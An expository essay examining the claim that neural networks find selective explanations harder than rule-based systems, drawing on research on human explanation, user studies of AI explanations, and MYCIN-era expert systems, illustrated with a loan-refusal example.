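# Why neural networks find it harder than rule-based systems to name the main causes of a decision

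## The claim and the two kinds of system it compares

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to make the decisions of computer systems understandable to people. These decisions usually have many causes, but someone who asks why a bank refused a loan usually wants to know only the one or two that matter. An explanation that names only those is a *selective explanation*. In 2019 four researchers in and around Paris wrote that being selective is harder for neural networks than for systems that follow explicit rules, and gave their reason in half a sentence. A 2020 survey of the field, since cited thousands of times, repeated the claim.

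For example, a lender might judge applications on five yes-or-no facts, each of which counts against the applicant if true: arrears on another loan, low income, high existing debt, less than a year in the present job, and less than a year at the present address. All five are true of one applicant. Two systems process the application, and both refuse it.

One of them holds written rules and works through them in order until one applies:

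- Rule 1: if the applicant is in arrears, refuse.
- Rule 2: if the applicant has a low income and high debt, refuse.
- Rule 3: otherwise, accept.

Rule 1 applies, so the system stops. Rule 2 would also have led to a refusal, but the system never reached it. The record of which rules a system applied, in order, is its *rule trace*. Here the trace contains only Rule 1, which shows that the lender refused because of arrears.

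The other system calculates a score instead of applying rules. It codes each fact as 1 for yes and 0 for no, multiplies each by a number called its *weight*, adds up the results and refuses if the sum reaches a threshold. Suppose every weight is 1 and the threshold is 3. The applicant scores 5, one point for each of five facts, including the arrears and the recent move, so the system refuses. It would still refuse without the arrears, or without any two of the five facts. The lender can print the whole calculation, and it is correct, but no fact in it stands out from the rest.

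Some of this contrast, though, comes from the numbers chosen rather than the kind of system. If the weight of arrears were 3 and the other weights were 0, the adding system would refuse exactly those applicants who are in arrears, for a reason as short as rule 1. Conversely, ten rules, one for each possible set of three facts, would give the same decisions as the original sum, and all ten would apply to this applicant. So the example cannot establish that rules make for shorter explanations. That requires an argument about what the two kinds of system are generally like.

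### Rules and weights

The rule-following system is a *symbolic model*, which reaches decisions by applying explicit rules or logical statements to named facts. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, which contrasts neural networks with this older tradition, Smolensky (1988) explains that an item in such a system is a symbol if it refers to something outside the system and the program operates on it by manipulating symbols. The word "arrears" in rule 1 is a symbol because it stands for the state of the applicant's other loan and the program checks for it in the applicant's file.

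The adding system is about the smallest possible *connectionist model*, the name cognitive scientists gave to neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a network as many simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a numerical activation, and each connection has a positive or negative weight. To find its own activation, a unit multiplies the activation of every unit that sends to it by the weight of the connection and adds up the products. Usually it then adjusts the sum, for instance by squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1 or by setting it to zero if it falls short of a threshold. Since all units do much the same arithmetic, what a network can do depends mainly on its weights. According to Smolensky, the weights encode the system's knowledge and have the same role as the program in a conventional computer.

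The lender's sum has five input units, one for each fact, and one output unit. Practical networks also have *hidden units* in between, often in many layers. Suppose the lender adds one layer of four hidden units. Each receives a weighted sum of all five facts, and the output unit receives a weighted sum of the four hidden activations. This raises the number of weights from five to 24. Arrears now affects the output through four routes, and it may push towards refusal along one and acceptance along another. If the hidden units have thresholds, how much arrears matters for a given applicant also depends on the other four facts, because they help determine which hidden units are active.

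A training program, rather than a person, sets the 24 numbers. In the most common method, backpropagation, the weights start at random values. The program then feeds in examples for which the desired output is known, compares the network's output with it, and changes every weight slightly to bring the two closer. Training typically takes hundreds of thousands of such rounds. For the lender, the examples would be past loans, with "refuse" as the desired output wherever the borrower failed to repay.

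This procedure affects explanation in two ways. First, the training examples specify only what the output units should do. The hidden units represent neither inputs nor outputs, so, as Smolensky observed, nothing in training specifies what their values should be, and a hidden unit need not correspond to anything the lender has a word for. Second, if recent movers defaulted more often in the past loans, backpropagation will tend to give a recent move some weight, whether or not moving contributes to default. A person writing rules can make the same mistake, but has to state it explicitly in a rule.

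Smolensky thought that the two kinds of model call for different kinds of explanation, and that explanations of networks resemble those in the physical sciences. A network often uses a great many small numerical operations to do what a symbolic model does in one discrete step, such as fetching an item from memory. It also typically uses the activity of many units to represent what the symbolic model represents with one symbol. A full account of either system is a list of what happened in it, but the network's list is very long and made up of numbers.

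The two kinds of system are not sharply divided. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020), which describes a network that handles analogies, treats symbolic and "subsymbolic" processing as two ends of a spectrum, each recognisable by its tendencies rather than by one defining property. Smolensky expected that some networks, described at a higher level, would appear to apply rules in sequence, although their behaviour would typically deviate from the rules in places. Researchers have also built hybrids for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples from the 1990s of networks that store and retrieve symbolic information. A claim about what is harder for "connectionist models" is therefore best read as a claim about a tendency. But connectionist models of one form or another are the computational basis of today's large language models, as *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge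 Still Stands* (2026) points out, so a 2019 remark in a paper about image captions also applies to chatbots.

### Where the claim comes from

The remark about selection comes from *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues, 2019), which the computer science bibliography dblp lists as *Highlighting Bias with Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*. The paper mainly argues for *neuro-symbolic systems*, which join a neural network to explicit rules, concepts or a *knowledge base* (a store of explicit facts and relations that a program can reason over), and proposes one whose knowledge base comes from the network's own data. The remark is part of the paper's motivation, and the paper contains no experiment relevant to it. The paper leaves even the evaluation of its proposed system to future work.

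The remark comes from a passage in which Bennetot and colleagues discuss the findings of Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of philosophical and psychological research on how people explain things to each other. They use each finding to argue for symbolic systems. One finding is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and a symbolic system's established rules can be used to answer that question. Another is that causes explain better than probabilities. Neural networks process data quantitatively, so somebody would have to translate their results into qualitative, causal terms, whereas a knowledge base can treat data qualitatively from the start.

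Bennetot and colleagues next discuss selection. Miller had reported that people pick one or two causes out of a possibly endless number, and Bennetot and colleagues take this to mean that an explanation need only focus on the main causes. To argue that this favours symbolic systems, they cite a 1954 paper by Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, on *spurious correlations*, in which two variables are correlated but neither causes the other. They cite Simon for the point that testing whether a correlation is genuine or spurious requires additional variables and equations. They conclude from this that "being selective is less straight-forward for connectionist models than for symbolic ones," and move on to the next topic.

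Most readers will have met the claim in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues in the journal *Information Fusion*. Its section 5.3, on the challenges of explaining deep learning, repeats the passage almost word for word but cuts part of it down to three bullet points. The bullets on rules and on knowledge bases keep their reasons, while the one on selection gives only the conclusion, without Simon's argument or any citation. Tecnalia, the lead author's research institute, lists 9,856 Scopus citations for the survey, so far more people have probably read the bare conclusion than the half-sentence of argument behind it. Three of the four people who wrote the 2019 paper (Bennetot, Díaz-Rodríguez and Chatila) also co-wrote the survey, so it doesn't count as a second opinion.

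The claim appears in both papers with the same misprint, "constrictive" where Miller has "contrastive", in the description of good explanations. Both papers describe the right idea, that an explanation should give the reason the system decided X rather than Y, so only the wording is wrong. But "constrictive" suggests narrowing down, and a reader could easily take it for another name for selection. In the lending example, a contrastive explanation gives the reason the lender refused the applicant *rather than accepting* them. Acceptance is the *contrast case*, or foil, which is the outcome the asker had in mind instead. The explanation is selective if it gives arrears as the reason and leaves out the other four facts.

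### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning of Bennetot and colleagues seems to be this:

1. A good explanation names only the main causes of a decision.
2. To name the main causes, one has to tell genuine correlations from spurious ones.
3. To tell genuine correlations from spurious ones, one needs further variables and equations.
4. Symbolic systems supply such further structure, and connectionist models do not.
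5. So being selective is less straightforward for connectionist models than for symbolic ones.

Premise 1 is slightly stronger than what they wrote. They said that naming the main causes is *sufficient*, so a longer explanation might be just as good. They also do not define a main cause. Premise 2 is implicit in the word "considering", which connects the remark about correlations to the conclusion about selection. They state only Premise 3 outright, citing Simon as their authority.

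The comparison depends entirely on premise 4, which is unstated, because the first three premises do not distinguish between the two kinds of system. If recent movers default more often only because people who lose their jobs both move house and miss payments, the lender needs data on job losses to find that out, whether the system uses the recent move in a written rule or gives it a weight in a sum. Bennetot and colleagues come closest to supporting premise 4 in the surrounding sentences about established rules and knowledge bases, and a knowledge base could record how job loss, moving and missed payments are related. But they never say that symbolic systems in general contain such information, or that networks could not use it.

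One could also build a different argument from the same paragraph. Just before the remark about Simon, Bennetot and colleagues mention a trade-off between how simple a description of a system is and how complete it is. A network has a great many parts, so perhaps any short account of it leaves out more than a short account of a list of rules would. This argument seems at least as promising as the one from correlations, and it doesn't need premises 2 to 4, but Bennetot and colleagues don't use it to draw their conclusion. If premise 4 is false, the conclusion therefore loses the support they gave it but may still be true for some other reason.

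The conclusion is also modest, because "less straight-forward" only compares difficulty. Every decision of every network could still have a good selective explanation, as long as finding it takes more work. The conclusion also doesn't imply that a symbolic system selects causes *well*. The symbolic system gives arrears as the reason for the refusal only because somebody put rule 1 above rule 2.

The original wording also leaves unclear who the explanations are for and who selects the causes. In the abstract they are for non-technical users, while in the introduction the case of interest is developers debugging their models. These two groups may want different causes. An applicant would like to hear about the arrears, whereas a developer looking for bias might care most about the recent move. Strictly speaking, it is explanations that are selective, but the sentence is about selective *models*,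 which could mean that the system itself picks out the causes or that a person or a second program does so afterwards. For the adding system, a second program could report the fact with the largest weight. With five equal weights it would need some other standard, and Bennetot and colleagues do not offer one.

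## What it means for an explanation to be selective

Premise 1 is that a good explanation names only the main causes of a decision, but Bennetot and colleagues did not specify what makes a cause a main one. Whether the premise is true therefore depends on how people pick causes and whether they benefit when someone else picks for them.

### Finding causes and choosing among them

Miller divides explaining into two steps. In the first, which psychologists call causal connection, a person works out what caused the event. In the second, explanation selection, the person picks a few of those causes to pass on. Miller argues that much work in explainable AI deals only with the first step. A program that extracts and displays the chain of causes behind a decision has attributed causes, but it has not necessarily explained anything, because most lay users could not understand the chain.

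A candidate cause can drop out at either step, and the psychologist Denis Hilton has a name for each case. Suppose a debt adviser hears that the lender with the written rules has refused her client, and she suspects low income and high debt. Then she learns that the client was also in arrears, which would be enough on its own to explain the refusal, so she now thinks it less likely that income and debt contributed. Hilton calls this *discounting*, which means lowering one's confidence that something was a cause at all.

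*Backgrounding*, by contrast, means leaving out facts that the explainer still believes are causes, because they don't answer the question. Suppose the lender that adds up points refuses a client with exactly three of the five facts: arrears, low income and high debt. He scores 3, just enough for a refusal, and would have scored 2 if any one of them had been absent, so all three are causes. The adviser knows this, but when the client asks why the lender refused him and accepted his brother, who has the same low income and high debt, she names only the arrears.

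If a program that explains decisions discounts a real cause, its explanation is false, and correcting it requires better information about the system. If it backgrounds the wrong cause, the explanation is true but doesn't answer the question that was asked. Fixing that requires more information about the question, not the system.

### The criteria people use

The brother is a contrast case, and according to Miller, people select causes mainly by the difference between the event and the contrast case. He credits the first clear definition to the philosopher Germund Hesslow, who analysed an explanation as a relation between an object, a set of comparison objects, and a property that the object has and the others lack. The philosopher Peter Lipton independently reached a similar view, which he called the *Difference Condition*. It states that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must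 cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller's example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods and labels one of them a fly rather than a beetle. The number of legs doesn't explain the label, because both have six, but the number of eyes does, because in Miller's simplified table flies have five and beetles have two.

A contrast reduces the number of facts an explanation can cite, but it often leaves more than one, so choosing among them requires another criterion. The applicant from the original example has all five facts against him. The adding lender accepts nobody who scores more than 2, so he differs from every accepted applicant in at least three facts, and the Difference Condition allows the lender to cite any of them. Even under the written rules he differs from every accepted applicant in at least two facts, because rule 2 would have rejected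 him even without the arrears.

One possible criterion for selecting causes is abnormality. Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed that people cite the conditions that are unusual against the background knowledge they share with the listener. The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger required both faulty seals and oxygen in the air. Oxygen is present at every launch, but most shuttles have sound seals, so "faulty seals" is the better explanation. Similarly, if half of all loan applicants have moved house in the past year and one in fifty is in arrears, the arrears stand out, even though each fact adds one point to the score.

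"Abnormal" can also mean "not allowed". Miller reports an experiment in which two people each take the last of the pens, but only one has permission. Participants rated the action of the person without permission as more than three times as strong a cause of the shortage, a difference that frequencies alone would not predict.

People also prefer explanations that cite deliberate acts. Hilton and colleagues described an accident on an icy road and varied the source of the ice. Participants thought that someone spraying the road on purpose was a better explanation than someone spilling water by accident, and that the spill was a better explanation than a storm. People may even cite a deliberate act instead of a more recent abnormal event. If a man dies after eating a poisoned meal, they name the poison as the cause, but if they learn that someone put it there to kill him, they name that act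 instead. Miller suggests that designers could label the inputs that represent deliberate acts and give them priority.

Finally, people care whether a cause was necessary or sufficient. Lipton imagined beetles whose wings grow longer at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. He held that the temperature is a better explanation than the mutation, even if we know which mutation a beetle has, because only the temperature is necessary. James Woodward argued that sufficiency matters too. A third mutation that lengthened the wings at any temperature would be a better explanation than a temperature and a mutation together.

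Neither criterion helps with the adding lender. No single fact was necessary, because the refusal would survive the loss of any two, and none was sufficient, because each adds only one point and a refusal takes three. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern devised a graded measure for cases like this. The *responsibility* of a cause is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before removing the cause would undo the outcome. Here N is 2, because two other facts must be removed before the refusal depends on the arrears. The arrears and the other four facts therefore each have a responsibility of one third. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) argues that necessary reasons suit human preferences better than sufficient ones, mainly because they convey more in less space. But it adds that necessary reasons do not always exist, and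 its argument rests on a comparison of formal properties, not on an experiment with people.

### An accident with thirty causes

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story for an experiment about a Mr Jones, who drives through a yellow light on his way home from work and dies when a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car. In one version he has taken an unusual route to enjoy the view along the beach. In the other he has taken his normal route but left a little early. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but when Hilton later drew its causal chain, he found over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident.

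Participants imagined being members of Mr Jones's family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who had read about the beach tended to mentally undo the choice of route, while those who had read the other version tended to undo the early departure. They did not simply pick the event that had been least probable in advance. In a second study by Kahneman and Tversky, participants asked to sympathise with the teenager's family more often undid something the teenager had done. The task measures which event people undo in imagination, which Miller treats as part of finding causes, but he notes that people use much the same criteria when they select causes.

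John Stuart Mill thought that choosing one cause over another was essentially arbitrary and philosophically wrong. In his view, if an accident needed thirty causes, there is no more reason to call one of them *the* cause than any other. Hesslow replied that selection cannot be arbitrary, because people seem to select causes in similar ways.

This reply is not quite enough, because people could all share the same bias, and their agreement would not make the beach route any more of a cause than the yellow light. Hesslow has a better answer, which is that people select the question. Once it is clear what someone is asking, and compared with what, the choice of relevant causes is no longer arbitrary. The philosopher N. R. Hanson described a road death that a physician attributes to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake and a planner to tall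 shrubs at the turning. All four can be right, because each answers a different question. Mill can therefore be right that the causes are all equally causes, even if, as Hesslow argues, only some of them answer the question being asked.

For premise 1, this means that the phrase "the main causes of a decision" is incomplete unless we know who the explanation is for, just as "the distance to London" is incomplete without a starting point. A lender cannot work out the main causes of a loan refusal once and store them in the file, because the applicant, his brother and a regulator may each need a different answer.

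### Selective, short, sparse and complete

Selective explanations tend to be short, but a short explanation can be badly selected. "Because there was oxygen in the air" is one such explanation of the Challenger disaster. People also sometimes want more than the shortest explanation. In the first user study of *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants compared two explanations of each loan decision. One told the applicant that the loan would have been approved even for a larger sum. The other added a supporting fact, such as a fair credit score. Participants found the longer explanation more useful 69% of the time. It was still selective, since it mentioned only two of the application's five features.

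Programmers often generate *counterfactual explanations*, which tell the user what change to the inputs would have altered the decision. They rate these explanations higher when they change fewer inputs (sparsity, which is similar to shortness) and change them by less (proximity). *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports two experiments on credit refusals in which these measures often failed to match users' preferences. Those preferences also depended on how hard a change seemed to the individual and on personal limits to what was acceptable. For example, an explanation that gives an applicant one change he cannot make is sparser than one that gives him two changes he can make, but it is less useful to him.

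A selective explanation can still be complete, depending on the question. Lipton pointed out that someone can answer "why P rather than Q?" completely without knowing all the causes of P, because only the differences matter. If the question has no contrast, a complete answer has to include all the causes. Some evidence favours giving people fairly complete explanations. In an experiment that Miller describes, Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave users of a music recommender explanations that varied in *soundness* (whether they were correct) and *completeness* (whether they covered all the underlying causes). Explanations that were both gave users the most accurate picture of the recommender, although they took more effort. Users liked the sound but incomplete ones least and asked for clarification of them more often. Kulesza and colleagues advised designers to be sound, be complete and not overwhelm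 people, and Miller observes that the third conflicts with the other two.

Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, use "selection" to mean choosing an explanation technique, not choosing which causes to mention. They are concerned with users who have several techniques available, such as a heat map over an image or a set of similar past cases, and choose one that cannot answer their question. To prevent this, they propose that a language model match the question to the technique. They argue from premises and leave it to later studies to test how often users choose badly. Solving this problem would not determine which of five facts to mention to an applicant.

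### Whether complexity defeats explanation

A more basic worry is that some systems may be too complicated to explain at all. The philosophers Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher (2021) deny this. They appeal to several accounts of scientific explanation, including Carl Hempel's, in which explaining an event means deducing it from true general laws and true particular facts. Replacing one of the laws with a hundred that jointly entail it makes the deduction longer but no less valid. So to explain how a network classifies an image, they would list every weight and connection, add the image's input values, and derive the output. For the lender's network with hidden units, the list would have 24 weights.

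Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that their thesis is either trivial or false. The thesis is trivial if "explanation" means whatever physically produced the output. If "explanation" means a true text that somebody could give, Páez thinks the thesis is false for three reasons. First, the effect of one input depends on all the others, so even a full view of the weights does not show how the inputs relate to the output. Second, nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings give equally accurate predictions. Third, a list of one network's weights is a long conjunction of particular facts, which Hempel would not have counted as a law.

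The argument about verification is the weakest. Many settings of the weights might have produced the same predictions, but the lender doesn't have to infer which one did, because it can look up its own weights. An applicant can't, so Páez has a point about outsiders. The argument about interacting inputs is much stronger, but it concerns whether the explanation is useful to a reader, and Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher had explicitly said they made no claim about how good an explanation is.

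Selection is a separate matter from either position. A full list of weights is about as unselective as an explanation can be. Even if Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher are right that every decision of a network has an explanation, the applicant may have no way to learn which one or two causes matter to him.

### Whether selective explanations help

Premise 1 is that selective explanations are *good*, and the experimental evidence for this is mixed. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, analysed answers collected from 698 people in 2022. Each participant read one of six scenarios in which an AI system makes a decision about a person, such as refusing a loan, diagnosing an illness or recommending a film, and then ranked six styles of explanation. The complete style listed all the causes. Three styles gave only minimal causes and contrasted the case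 with another person who had the opposite outcome, the same person at an earlier time, or a hypothetical change in circumstances. The other two compared the person with someone who had received the same outcome, one briefly and one in full.

Across all scenarios, the complete explanation came first on every measure, including understandability, trust and overall preference. Participants found it harder to pick out the important information in it, but felt that it helped them most to understand the decision. The exception was the refused loan, where the most popular explanations were the hypothetical change (in effect, "you could have had the loan if you had earned more") and the contrast with another applicant. Premise 1 therefore has the most support in the kind of case this report began with, where there are two clear outcomes and the person wanted the one they didn't get.

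Every contrastive explanation in the study was also brief, so it is hard to tell whether contrast or brevity was responsible. The brief explanation that offered no opposite outcome for comparison came last on every measure, so brevity alone did not make people like an explanation. Ahn and colleagues also measured opinions rather than understanding, and the two can differ. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), on programs that act on explicit beliefs and goals, cites an experiment by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues with self-driving cars. In that experiment, contrastive explanations did not significantly improve participants' understanding, but they did help participants judge who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

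*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether selection improves people's decisions. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a neural network that was right about 85% of the time. For each review, a program highlighted the ten words that contributed most to the network's prediction. In the selective version, a second program, trained on people's judgments of which words mattered, greyed out the highlighted words it predicted people would consider irrelevant.

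In the first study, with 118 participants, a control group saw the ordinary highlights. Everyone else first gave their own judgments, then saw a selective version based on them. They felt they understood the network better than the control group did, but their accuracy was not significantly different. All participants saw the same 20 reviews, two of which accounted for a large share of the mistakes. The second study, with 161 participants, used the earlier group's judgments. Among people who saw randomly drawn reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%, and the share of wrong predictions they accepted fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. Among those who saw the original 20 reviews, there was again no significant gain.

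These figures need some care because Lai and colleagues had arranged for the network to be wrong on half of the reviews, so that there would be plenty of errors to catch. If the network had been wrong only 15% of the time and participants had followed its right and wrong predictions at the same rates as in the study, their accuracy would have risen from about 88% to about 91%.

More importantly for premise 1, the program did not select the main causes of the network's prediction. The words it greyed out most often included "this", "movie" and "is", and they had all contributed to a prediction. When the network was wrong, it had often relied on such words, and greying them out meant that more of the remaining highlights supported the right answer. So the selection helped people judge the review by playing down some of the words that had influenced the network. Lai and colleagues acknowledge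 a tension between selective explanations and *faithful* ones, which name what actually produced the decision, and this is why they greyed the words out instead of removing them. If a lender built the same filter from its loan officers' views of what is relevant, it might well grey out the recent move, which a developer looking for bias would need to see.

### What selection demands of a system

An explanation can be selective only if there are separate candidates to select from. The debt adviser could name the arrears and leave out the income because she received them as separate items and could imagine removing either one while keeping the other. Both lenders' inputs are separate in this way. It is less clear what the separate candidates would be inside a network, where a hidden unit may mix all five facts together.

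The other things that selection needs are not part of either lender's decision procedure. One is a contrast case, the alternative to what happened. Miller gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the alternative was to leave the door closed. It fails if the alternative was to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. People often leave the contrast unsaid, and listeners usually infer it from tone and context. A program would have to prompt the user for it or use a default, such as what happens in the normal case.

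That default assumes a standard of what is normal. If "normal" means statistically common, a lender could get the standard from its past applications, however it makes its decisions. Such frequencies are present in a network's training data but not in three written rules. "Normal" can also mean permitted, as when taking a pen without permission counts as abnormal, and this standard requires someone to state what is permitted.

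Selecting causes also requires a model of the listener. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to another person. Some believed that this person already knew about George's character, and others that he already knew the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to cite whichever unusual fact they thought the listener did not have. What a listener can follow matters as well. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), participants chose between explanations of the same prediction, some of which used features picked partly for being easy to understand. They preferred these an estimated 64.5% of the time with telecoms data and 71.5% with medical data. What the listener wants to do with the answer may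 matter most. Lai and colleagues suggest that a loan officer should see the facts she considers relevant, an engineer the facts that should not have counted, and a refused applicant the facts he can change.

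## How rule-based systems choose what to say

According to premise 4, symbolic systems supply the extra structure needed to pick out main causes. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied rules collected from human specialists, are a good test of this because their builders worked for years on getting explanations out of them. One of the first was MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University built to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) wrote in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* that the program must not be a "black box", and gave this as perhaps the main reason for choosing symbolic reasoning over a purely statistical method. If rules make it easy to select causes, we should see that in MYCIN.

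### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

In 1975 MYCIN had about 200 rules. Each had one or more conditions and a conclusion, and most conclusions carried a *certainty factor*, a number for how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. For example, if an organism was round and tested negative on the Gram stain, a laboratory dye test, one rule concluded with a certainty of 0.8 that it was *Neisseria*.

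MYCIN works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it finds the rules that draw conclusions about identity and checks their conditions. If a condition concerns something it has not yet established, establishing it becomes a new goal, which MYCIN pursues by trying other rules or asking the doctor. As it works, it records a rule trace, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues call the history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each entry contains a goal and the question or rules used to pursue it. For each rule, the tree also records whether it succeeded and, if not, why it failed.

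In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the program prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. The program finds its current goal and the rule that led to the question in the tree, and prints both. The goal is to find the organism's category. The rule has four conditions, and three are already established: the organism is Gram-negative, is rod-shaped, and can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the program will conclude with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. When the doctor types WHY again, the program moves one level up the tree and prints the rule that uses the category to identify the organism.

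The HOW command moves down the tree instead. The doctor types HOW and the number of a condition, and the program looks up how it established that condition. For whether the organism grows with or without oxygen, it prints the number and certainty of the rule it used. For the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

A program can also use the trace to answer some contrastive questions. When a user asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, the program searched for rules that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and found one. It reported that the rule requires a round organism and that this one was a rod. This supports Bennetot and colleagues' point that explicit rules make it possible to look up why one outcome occurred rather than another.

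### Complete answers, not selective ones

An explanation program can read named facts from such a trace, because the rule authors used medical vocabulary and MYCIN's builders wrote a template for turning each element of a rule into English. The trace also records the reasoning in discrete steps and shows which rules succeeded and which failed.

Scott and colleagues wanted to give users access to as much of MYCIN's knowledge as possible and to answer every question completely, rather than to select causes. When a user asked how MYCIN knew that an organism was *E. coli*, it listed all three rules that had contributed, with the running total of certainty after each one (0.47, 0.55 and 0.74), and the doctor's own earlier suggestion that the organism was *E. coli* (certainty 0.3). It did not pick out any of the four as the main reason. When a user asked how it had used a single fact, whether the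 organism needed oxygen, it listed 17 rules by number: three that had used the fact, five that had failed because of it, and nine that would have used it but had failed for other reasons.

MYCIN's answers to WHY were much shorter, but only because each one usually covered a single rule. The program showed the next step in the chain, whether or not that step was interesting, and the doctor chose where to look next. MYCIN also largely left the selection to the user when answering general questions about its rules, often printing a list of rule numbers and prompting the user to choose which ones to see.

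### What the rules leave out

MYCIN's rules seemed suitable for teaching medical students, so William Clancey, a member of the team, built a tutoring program called GUIDON around them. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), he reports that MYCIN's explanations could do little for a student, which he found "completely surprising".

Clancey's best-known example is the rule that if a patient is under eight, MYCIN should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that he puzzled over this rule soon after joining the project. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. It is correct because the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule leaves out this reason because MYCIN can avoid prescribing tetracycline to children without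 it.

MYCIN could use the trace to explain that it had rejected tetracycline because the patient was six. That explanation is correct and names a single cause, but it won't help a parent who wonders why age matters.

Adding the missing causes creates a new selection problem, because the system then has more steps it could include in an explanation and must leave more of them out. Clancey expands the rule into a chain: the drug binds to growing bone, the teeth discolour, this is an undesirable change in the body, so the program should not prescribe it. He then observes that the choice of steps is arbitrary, because one could expand each of them further and soon reach the theory of chemical bonding. Someone has to decide which steps to explain, and this depends on the purpose of the explanation and what the listener already knows.

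The rules also omitted the strategy behind them. MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial, because the people who wrote the rules put the conditions in that order, but the program did not record why they had done so. It tried the rules for a single goal in numerical order, which Clancey calls "fixed, but completely arbitrary". Because MYCIN tried all the relevant rules, their order affected which questions came first but not which rules could contribute to the conclusion.

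One of Clancey's experiments comes close to selecting a main cause. A MYCIN rule about meningitis has five conditions:

1. The infection that requires treatment is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

One MYCIN rule has five conditions, and if all of them hold, it suggests two bacteria that may be responsible. A doctor would probably call this a rule about alcoholism, because the first three conditions only determine when the rule is relevant, and the age condition stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. But the rule format does not distinguish between these roles, and MYCIN checks all five conditions.

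Clancey wrote a program to explain 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis, including this one. It removed the conditions that set the context and those that, like the age condition, screen out pointless questions. For the vast majority of rules, this left exactly one condition, which the program then related to the course of an infection. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient susceptible to infection. The program reduced five conditions to one, which is good evidence that rules can support selective explanations. But it could do so only because it had information about each condition's role, which MYCIN's rules do not state.

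### Ratings of importance

MYCIN also gave every user the same explanation. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, describe a prototype that varied the explanation with the user's knowledge. It stored medical knowledge in a *semantic network*, a symbolic model (not a neural network) in which rules link concepts. The person who built the knowledge base rated every concept for complexity and importance.

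Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program adds 2 to this number to get an upper limit, and mentions the concepts whose complexity lies between the two numbers. It also mentions the first and last concepts in the chain, and any concept whose importance is at least 2 points above the user's expertise, whatever their complexity. If it leaves out a concept, it links the neighbouring ones directly so that the explanation still makes sense.

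Wallis and Shortliffe illustrate this with a simplified account of how overactive parathyroid glands, which help control calcium in the body, can cause kidney stones. The table gives their ratings and shows which steps the program mentions to users with expertise 3 and 6.

| Step in the causal chain | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | mentioned | mentioned |
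| Raised cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | omitted | omitted |
| More active bone-dissolving cells | 8 | 1 | omitted | mentioned |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | omitted | mentioned |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | mentioned | mentioned |
| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | omitted | mentioned |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | omitted | omitted |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | mentioned | mentioned |

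The user with expertise 3 learns that the glands raise calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. The user with expertise 6 gets four intermediate steps instead of one. Blood calcium has a complexity rating of 3, which is too simple for this user's range of 6 to 8. The program includes it only because its importance is 8, exactly 2 points above the user's expertise.

The program selects what to say automatically, but only after a person has rated how important each concept is. Wallis and Shortliffe recognised this limitation and proposed that future research find ways to derive the ratings from the network itself. They also gave each concept a single rating, although what counts as a main cause depends on the question. They note that biochemical detail may be unimportant for understanding hormonal disorders but important for diseases of glycogen storage. They report no test of whether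 users understood more or preferred the results.

There were also attempts to select rules without new ratings. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a review of explanation in expert systems, describes a program called TEIRESIAS that used the certainty factors already in the rules. It treated rules with high certainty factors as common knowledge that would tell the user little, and users could set a threshold for leaving them out. This requires no extra work from the builder, but certainty is a poor guide to relevance. All the lender's rules are certain, including "if the applicant is in arrears, refuse", so the filter would leave them all out.

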